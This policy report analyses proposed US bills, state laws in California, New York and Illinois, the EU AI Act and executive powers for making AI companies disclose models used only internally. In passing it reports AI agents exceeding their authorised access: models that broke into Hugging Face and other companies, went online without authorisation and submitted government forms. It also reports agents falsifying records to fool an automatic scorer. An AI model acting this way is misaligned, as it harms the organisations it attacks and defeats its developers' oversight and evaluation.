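Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies developing advanced AI systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN. WLRN mentions no government power to trigger a shutdown, and its account leaves unclear whether the bill would cover a system that only employees use.

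The sponsors' aim fits the events of that week, but an off switch works only if the company knows where every copy is running. OpenAI did not know this when it shut down the prototype's model family. A law requiring companies to keep an up-to-date record of running models might help more than one requiring an off switch.

On 9 September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. They cited the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that AI systems can attack others without anyone noticing. Their bill would direct NIST to develop methods for finding and controlling AI agents, and to write guidelines for organisations on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. An AI company could apply these guidelines to its internal agents, but they would be weaker than a duty to report or a power to inspect.

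Gottheimer is also associated with a proposal for mandatory assessments of AI models. WLRN does not mention these assessments in its account of the Stop Rogue AI Act, so the bill can't be used as evidence of what they would cover or when they would take place.

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a disclosure bill on 24 September. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for "certain AI companies", according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The bill would help officials with an undisclosed model only if companies had to tell an agency about models in the laboratory, rather than just tell the public about products on sale. The choice of the FTC, a consumer-protection and competition agency, doesn't settle which kind of disclosure the senators intend.

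The most sweeping proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. On 3 September they announced plans for a permanent ban on "superintelligence". Their summary defines this as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that is capable enough to dominate humans. The ban would cover development as well as deployment, so a company could not avoid it by keeping the system in-house. It would be hard to enforce without a way to find out what companies are developing.

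### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these measures appears to have passed either chamber by December 2026. LegiScan's latest entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In early November, Baker Botts still described several competing proposals as under consideration.

Bills that were pending before the midterm elections of 3 November are still alive, but they will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any that have not passed by then will have to start again, with new committees and possibly new sponsors. Warner wants a law by the end of the year, which is only a few weeks away. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress can't rush AI legislation, and Trump has dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown. Because Thune supports them, the Senate negotiations have the best chance of leading to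 a quick vote, but their effect on internal models is among the least certain.

In the table, "not established" means that the public descriptions of a measure leave the point open.

| Measure | What triggers the duty | Does "deploy" or "release" include internal use? | What the company must hand over | Can the government stop internal use? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Training above 10^26 operations | No, but the duty to cooperate starts with training | Code, data, weights and technical details, on request | No | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
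| Great American AI Act | See the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it | See the FRONTIER Act | See the FRONTIER Act | See the FRONTIER Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | No, but several duties name internal use | Incident reports, risk summaries, and access for a verifier | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary | Referred to two House committees in July 2026 |
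| Secure AI Development Act | Dangerous capabilities | Almost certainly not | Weights and software, 21 days before the model enters commerce | No | Published in July 2026; no vote reported |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Not established | Not established | Reportedly, 45 days of access | Not established | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill | Not established | Not established | Incident reports; the rest not established | Not established | No introduction reported |
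| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus a revenue or spending test | Not established | Test findings, safety plans and incident reports | Probably, but only through a judge at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developing "advanced" AI; definition not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Introduced in July 2026; no vote reported |
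| Stop Rogue AI Act | None reported; NIST would write guidelines | Not established | Nothing reported | No such power reported | Announced on 9 September |
| Gottheimer's mandatory assessments | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | No text identified |
| Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford bill | Being one of "certain AI companies" | Not established | Disclosures; contents not established | Not established | Announced on 24 September |
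| Sanders and Casar ban | Developing or deploying "superintelligence" | The ban covers development too | Not established | Banned outright, according to the summary | Announced on 3 September |

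## How do state and European laws treat a company's own use of a model?

California, New York and Illinois already have laws that cover a company's own use of a frontier model. Large developers must explain publicly how they manage the risks of internal use, and they must send state officials confidential summaries of the risks they find. None of the three states requires a company to list the models its staff are using. The EU's AI Act is mainly meant for products on the market. It covers internal use less directly than the state laws do, but its penalties are much higher.

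### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer" that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Like the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company.

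The duties on internal use are separate. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things:

- how it reviews risks and safeguards before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight;
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and by its own staff.

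The company must also follow the framework it publishes. If it promises to test every model before staff use it and then skips a test, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The company writes its own promises, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the statute also does not define "extensively".

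Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The threshold for a catastrophic risk, as in the FRONTIER Act, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

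The office gets only a summary of the company's assessment. SB 53 doesn't specify what companies should disclose about internal deployments, so the summary doesn't have to name models, give test results or describe what staff use the models for. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* was written partly to fill this gap. An official might work out from a summary that an unannounced model exists, but SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the underlying tests, inspect the company or stop it from using the model.

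Federal officials may never see the summaries of internal use either. SB 53 expressly allows California to share incident reports and employees' reports with the federal government, but that clause does not mention the summaries, which are the documents most likely to reveal an undisclosed model.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Other staff who report a violation can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. Having a secret model is not in itself a violation, so an employee would also need to know of a danger or a broken rule.

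### Which incidents a company must report

A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

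Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

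The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and the reported damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the last category could apply. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this deception was not aimed at its monitoring. The category also excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but that exclusion probably would not help OpenAI because its test was designed to elicit hacking.

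Even if the incident qualified, the report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI connected the attack to its agents and two weeks after it told the public. The agents' unauthorised internet access in late May would have been even harder to fit into any of the four categories.

The three break-ins by Anthropic's models fit the definition even less well. The models attacked real companies, but nothing Anthropic published suggests that they deceived Anthropic. California's law therefore probably did not require a report of any of the three, and it may not have required one from OpenAI. To require reports of such incidents, a legislature would have to remove the condition that somebody is hurt, or add unauthorised access to another organisation's computers to the list.

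SB 53 also has a gap in its penalties, because it requires all frontier developers to report incidents but sets a fine only for large developers. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product to sell, could probably fail to report an incident without being fined, even if it had trained a model above the threshold.

### New York: the same definition, with a register

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the law's operative text, so descriptions of the 2025 version may be out of date.

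The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text defines "deploy" exactly as California does, so internal use is not deployment. It also copies California's duties on internal use, revenue threshold and four kinds of critical safety incident. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, so New York would get reports faster than California, but on the same narrow set of events.

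New York differs more from California in what its officials can do with the information. A company needs their agreement to submit summaries on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California the company decides. New York officials may also share the summaries with other government bodies, which could include federal agencies. If a summary raised concerns about a model's hacking ability, they could forward it to the NSA.

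The RAISE Act also creates a register. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and it faces a fine of $1,000 a day if it does. The requirement applies even to a company that has released no models, if it has enough revenue. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but not its models.

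A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may adopt further reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. It could use this power, without a new statute, to require companies to list regularly the frontier models they use internally. Companies might challenge such a rule, but the law's wording is broad enough to make it a serious option.

The law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it might not cover a model that staff use only in California. The company would find it harder to argue that the law doesn't apply once employees in a New York office use the model.

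### Illinois: do the audits cover internal use?

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law largely follows those of California and New York, but it also requires yearly independent audits, which they do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The audits required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* cover internal use. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with Section 10. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework on internal use and to send quarterly summaries to the state's emergency agency.

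To check whether a company reviewed the risks before it used its models extensively, an auditor will need to know which models staff were using. The company must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor may therefore become the first outsider with a legal right to learn of an undisclosed model. The company may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes.

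However, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10, not whether a model is safe enough to use. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully. The verifier in the FRONTIER Act would have a broader task, because it would judge whether the precautions were adequate.

Officials will also see less than the auditor. The company sends them a redacted copy of the audit report. They can ask to see the report itself, but the company may still remove trade secrets and security details. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is "deployed" plus five years. Deployment means giving a model to a third party, so it is unclear how long the company must keep the report for a model that never leaves the company.

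| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public framework covers internal use | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Quarterly, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Quarterly, unless the state agrees to another schedule | Quarterly, unless the state agrees to another schedule |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
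| Register of large developers | No | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills on outside assessment. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI safety risks (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from his office).

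These descriptions cover who may assess AI and under what standards, but they mention no duty to have a model assessed, whether it is public or internal. A company could presumably invite a verifier to examine a model that only its staff use, but it would have little reason to if it wanted to keep the model secret. The two laws may matter more for Illinois, which will need qualified auditors by 2028.

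### Why European duties begin at the market

The AI Act follows European product-safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product and then sells it, and that the public is at risk mainly after the sale. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, therefore begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. This means supplying it there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

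Internal use can still bring a model under the Act, but the legal argument is indirect. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model together with the software that makes it usable. A company can put a system into service "for own use", even if nobody outside the company gets it. According to Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A coding agent is a system because it connects a model to tools. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies use internally for real work, as long as they use them in the EU.

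An exception in the same recital weakens this conclusion. The duties for models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. A company could describe its research model in those terms, but less convincingly if the model wrote most of the code behind the company's products, as Anthropic says its models do. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding as its articles are, so a court could read both passages narrowly.

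The Act also has several provisions on research:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this covers a model built to study safety, for example, but not one that speeds up the development of commercial models.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or a system is put into service. On their reading, the exemption ends when staff begin to use the system for ordinary work.
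- The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This gives a company another argument that its internal model is outside the rules.

Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the main legal boundaries remain untested. Their reading is strongest for a model that writes production code in a company's Paris office. It is weakest for a prototype that a few researchers test in San Francisco, because that model is not in service in the EU and may still be at the research stage. OpenAI's prototype was much closer to the San Francisco example.

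### What the code of practice adds

Companies can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states.

Companies that sign the chapter agree to assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the period before release. They must evaluate a model again at certain points, such as when its training compute increases or it gains more tools or permissions. This suits internal use well, because a company may gradually give the same model more access to its systems without launching a new version. However, the company decides how much risk is acceptable and whether a change is large enough to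 require a new report.

The code also calls for more detail about internal use than the American laws do. For each model, a company must write a Model Report that describes how it has used the model and expects to use it. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, this includes the model's part in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". An official could learn from such a report that a company had used a model to train its successor.

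A company must submit a Model Report only if it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly get the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. The Model Report is therefore most useful for looking back at how staff used a model that the company later decided to sell.

The code's incident-reporting requirements are less closely tied to release. They apply throughout a model's life and cover "serious cybersecurity breaches", a category that fits the events at Hugging Face much better than any of California's four. The Act must still apply to the model, however, and it probably did not apply to OpenAI's prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. If OpenAI had placed that model on the European market by then, the code might have required a report, even though that model accounted for only a small share of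 the activity.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let it ask a provider for the documents the rules require and for any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model using the provider's interface or the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

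These powers go well beyond California's, but they apply to providers of general-purpose models as the Act defines them. A company asked about an internal model could reply that the model is not on the market, so the duties have not begun. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the market would also have no effect if the model was never on it. The Commission is in a stronger position with a company that already sells models in Europe, because it can ask how the company used those models to develop others.

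Article 52 of the EU AI Act may be the closest that current law comes to requiring companies to disclose an unreleased model. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The preamble notes that providers plan their computing power well ahead, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. The Commission could therefore hear of a model months before release. But a company with no plan to offer the model in Europe can argue that the Act doesn't cover it.

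### What these duties have produced so far

California's duty on internal use has been in force longer than any other in the United States. Under the default schedule, large developers should have sent the Office of Emergency Services at least three rounds of summaries by December 2026. The public cannot read them, and the state does not appear to have published even a count, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned its prototype before July, or whether Anthropic's mentioned the research model that broke into a company's application.

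From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Neither report will cover the summaries. The incident report may be nearly empty because the definition of an incident is so narrow, which would be poor evidence that little had gone wrong. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

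California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 over internal use, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a formal demand concerning an internal model. By December, the Commission had held its powers for only four months, and the laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

It is unclear whether SB 53 has influenced company practice. Less than two months after the law began to require frameworks that cover decisions about internal use, Anthropic held its first alignment review of a model before wide use by staff. But the company gave a different reason for the review, and it might have held one without the law.

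California's duties on internal use have so far had their clearest effect on other legislatures. New York and Illinois adopted them almost word for word, and the FRONTIER Act includes similar quarterly summaries. Lawmakers copied California's approach before there was public evidence that the summaries had given officials useful information. California could help provide that evidence, without revealing any company's secrets, by publishing how many summaries it has received, how many mentioned an unreleased model and whether it asked any follow-up questions.

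### What a federal law would displace

The FRONTIER Act's ban on certain state requirements would displace most of the duties described here: the public frameworks, the quarterly summaries, the incident reports and the Illinois audits. Some provisions might survive. California's whistleblower protections restrain employers and do not require a company to disclose anything. The registers in New York and Illinois cover ownership and contacts, not catastrophic risk. Courts would probably have to decide whether the ban covers these provisions.

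Anthropic's draft would override at least California's law, and the three-year block in the Great American AI Act draft could override more. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would leave all three state laws in place.

The states have partly prepared for federal rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A confidentiality clause in a federal testing agreement might therefore limit what a company has to tell California. California and New York may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own, though New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole Act, but only if those rules required equivalent independent audits. Executive Order 14409 would not qualify in any of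 the three states, because it requires neither incident reports nor audits.

President Trump has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Skadden warned that the Justice Department might challenge New York's law. The order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so companies must follow New York's law unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

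## Could the president require disclosure without a new law?

The president could probably use the Defense Production Act to require AI companies to report on their unreleased models, as President Biden did in 2023, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. He has much weaker authority to make them hand over the models for testing, which was the America First Policy Institute's second option.

The president would need a statute to order AI companies to disclose information, even for national security reasons. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor a statute gave him that power. The main existing laws the president might use are the Defense Production Act, export-control law and emergency economic powers. The government can also set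 terms for the companies it buys from.

### Biden's order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
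- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous.

The duty applied whether or not a model was released. Until the department set a permanent definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

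The Commerce Department began by surveying companies in early 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that it had conducted or planned to conduct within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies at first.

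Under this rule, officials could have learned of an undisclosed model months before it existed, whereas the institute's trigger applies only once a model performs as well as the company's best. But Biden's order required companies only to give officials information about models, not to let them use or test one.

The department had not yet adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. During his campaign, he had promised to repeal the order, calling it a danger to innovation. No court had ruled on the order's legality before it was revoked.

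### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, while Title III provides money to expand production. Title VII contains other powers, including, according to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*, the power to direct assessments of the country's industrial base.

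Biden's reporting requirement relied on section 705, in Title VII. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect records and premises.

Critics of Biden's order argued that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies for national defence, not to regulate the safety of commercial software. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act, so the government has to connect its questions to the Act's purposes. Critics could also cite the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or political importance.

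The government has a good reply to objections to a reporting requirement. Section 705 expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and the Commerce Department has long used it for compulsory surveys of other industries. The connection to defence is also easier to show than it was in 2023, because Trump's memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to obtain the most advanced models. A duty to answer questions would also restrict companies much less than a ban or a licensing requirement, which weakens the major-questions argument.

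The reply is most convincing for questions about which models a company has, how much computing power they use and how well the company protects the weights. It is less convincing for continuous reports on whether a model acts against its developers' instructions, although the government could argue that the armed forces need reliable models.

Officials might instead seek access to a model by placing a priority order under Title I for the best one a company has, released or not. This would suit the institute's aim of letting the NSA use the model to find security flaws. But the Congressional Research Service says the president must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A model can be copied almost for free, so it fits oddly under a law about shortages, although the computing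 power that runs it may be scarce. Officials might also try to test a model under section 705's power to inspect property, but Congress wrote that power with factories and account books in mind.

The House bill to renew the Act, H.R. 7688, would limit the president's use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

Some critics think presidents already stretch the Act too far. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argued that administrations of both parties had turned the law into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. In April 2026 Trump used the Act to support natural gas storage and processing. An administration that considers gas storage essential to national defence could easily argue that frontier AI is too, though a court might be harder to persuade.

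### The export controls of June 2026

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement did not cover permanent residents, so some of the Chinese researchers the institute worries about could have kept using the models if Anthropic had not turned the models off for everyone.

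The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company in confidence that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explained that the department often sends these notices to chip companies about particular customers in China, but a notice covering every foreign person in the world was unprecedented.

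The department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

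| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign persons, including Anthropic's staff | Same |
| 26 June | Exemption for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |

The institute wrote that the 26 June exemption covered both models, but Mayer Brown and the five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August say it covered only Mythos 5. The 30 June letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models".

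An 18 June letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) asked the department to identify every power it had relied on. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

### Is using a model an export?

Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export powers. A bill now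 before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have that power.

The department could reply that access lets rivals copy a model's abilities through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unpersuasive. Experts can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as an export of this kind.

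An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

The legal position is different for an undisclosed model. An engineer who works directly with the weights has the technology itself, and according to the essay, this is probably a release. Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 fell under an exception for widely distributed software, which could not cover a secret model. The department's powers may therefore be stronger over foreign engineers inside a company than over its foreign customers. The doubts about remote access still apply to employees who only type questions into the model.

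### Why the controls did not cover a successor

As the institute pointed out, the June letter covered only the two models it named. Officials can name only models they know about.

The department could avoid this by controlling any model with specified abilities. Mayer Brown suggested that the department might publish such a control in a temporary category for newly identified technologies, which would also give companies advance notice of the government's concerns. A company would then need a licence before foreign engineers could work with the weights of an undisclosed model with those abilities, and its application would reveal that the model existed.

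Because AI companies employ many foreign researchers, this could work as an indirect disclosure requirement. But a company could avoid applying by restricting the model to American citizens and permanent residents, and officials would again know nothing about it. The company would also have to judge for itself whether its model met the definition.

### Emergency economic powers

Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him regulate, and demand reports on, transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Biden relied on it for a separate part of Executive Order 14110 that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models on their computers.

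The statute is poorly suited to an American company that uses its own model in its own data centre, because there may be no foreign party. Foreign employees or investors might provide a connection, but that would be a weak basis for a duty meant to cover every frontier developer.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay considered these powers an even weaker basis for the June controls than export law. The statute bars restrictions on "informational materials", and the customer suing over the June letter argues that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. An existing emergency order on information technology would not help much either, because it is meant to keep dangerous foreign products out of the United States.

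### Government contracts

The government could also make disclosure a condition of its contracts. Any company that wanted to sell AI to the Pentagon would have to agree to tell officials about its unreleased models, and could lose the contract if it didn't. This would need no new law if the condition were closely related to the purchase. An agency that relies on a company's models has good reason to ask whether a more capable model inside the company could tamper with them.

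Broader contract conditions would be legally riskier. Courts blocked Biden's requirement that federal contractors have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, partly because they doubted that a law about efficient purchasing allowed it. They might similarly doubt that the law lets the government use a small software contract to supervise a company's entire research programme.

The government's influence as a customer also varies between companies. In February the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over contract terms. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, and that contract gave OpenAI a reason to cooperate. A company that officials have already excluded has less federal business to lose, and a company with no federal contracts, such as a young laboratory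 with no product, has none to lose.

### Compelled speech

Even if a statute gave the president power to demand reports, companies could object that the First Amendment protects them from being forced to speak. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess how their services might harm children and give the assessment to the state's Attorney General on request. The court held that California was probably forcing companies to give opinions on a disputed subject. A company might make the same argument against an order to assess whether its model could cause a catastrophe.

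The government's main reply is that it already requires companies to report many facts, including their income, their finances and injuries to their workers. Those are the same kind of fact as how much computing power a company used, when its staff began using a model and how the model scored on a test. The California case also concerned harm from online content, which is itself protected speech, unlike breaking into a computer.

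The objection therefore matters more for how officials word their questions than for whether they can ask them. A request for test results and existing risk assessments would be easier to defend than one that required the company to write a new opinion.

### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it ruled that hotels must have a chance to challenge a police demand for their guest registers before they can be punished for refusing.

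There is an exception for closely regulated industries, but the Court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. AI companies do not have a comparable history of regulation.

The Fourth Amendment may leave room for some disclosure requirements. Inspectors can get a warrant for a routine inspection without suspecting a crime if they show that they chose the business under reasonable standards. The government has to show even less to demand written reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may require reports if it has the authority to ask, the demand is specific enough and the information is relevant. A monthly report on undisclosed models could meet that test if a company could go to court before facing a penalty. Permanent access to a company's internal systems would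 be much harder to defend.

### What only Congress can provide

The president cannot create a new crime or fine by order. In October the White House task force told AI companies that reporting security incidents was a national security duty and not voluntary, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The article described an incident in which an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public State Department form in August, and another in May. It did not specify how officials would check compliance or what would happen to companies that failed to report.

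An order based on an existing statute can use that statute's penalties, but they may not suit the purpose. Wilfully refusing to provide information under section 705 carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, although the prison term might concern its executives. Wilful export violations can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, but only where there is an export. Congress would have to pass the FRONTIER Act before its penalties of up to $10 million a day could apply.

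Congress also controls federal spending. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the order's cybersecurity clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Compulsory testing of every company's internal models would require more experts and secure computers than a voluntary scheme with a few participants.

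Companies would also want firm rules on confidentiality. Section 705 protects information that a company gives in confidence, but the president can lift that protection if he decides that national defence requires it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that under the voluntary framework, companies have to negotiate the details themselves, and litigants might later subpoena what they share about security flaws. Congress could limit who sees the reports, exempt them from public-records requests and punish officials who leak them. Clear rules would also protect the government, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential.

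An order is also easy to undo. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. The Defense Production Act needs regular renewal, and it lapsed for part of October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress most recently extended it from 30 September to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap spending law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). H.R. 7688 would extend it to 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August.

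A few parts of the Act never expire, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among them. But section 705 itself states that the president may gather information for two years after the Act ends. If the Act lapsed again, a president could rely on that sentence, though companies could reasonably argue that the power had expired.

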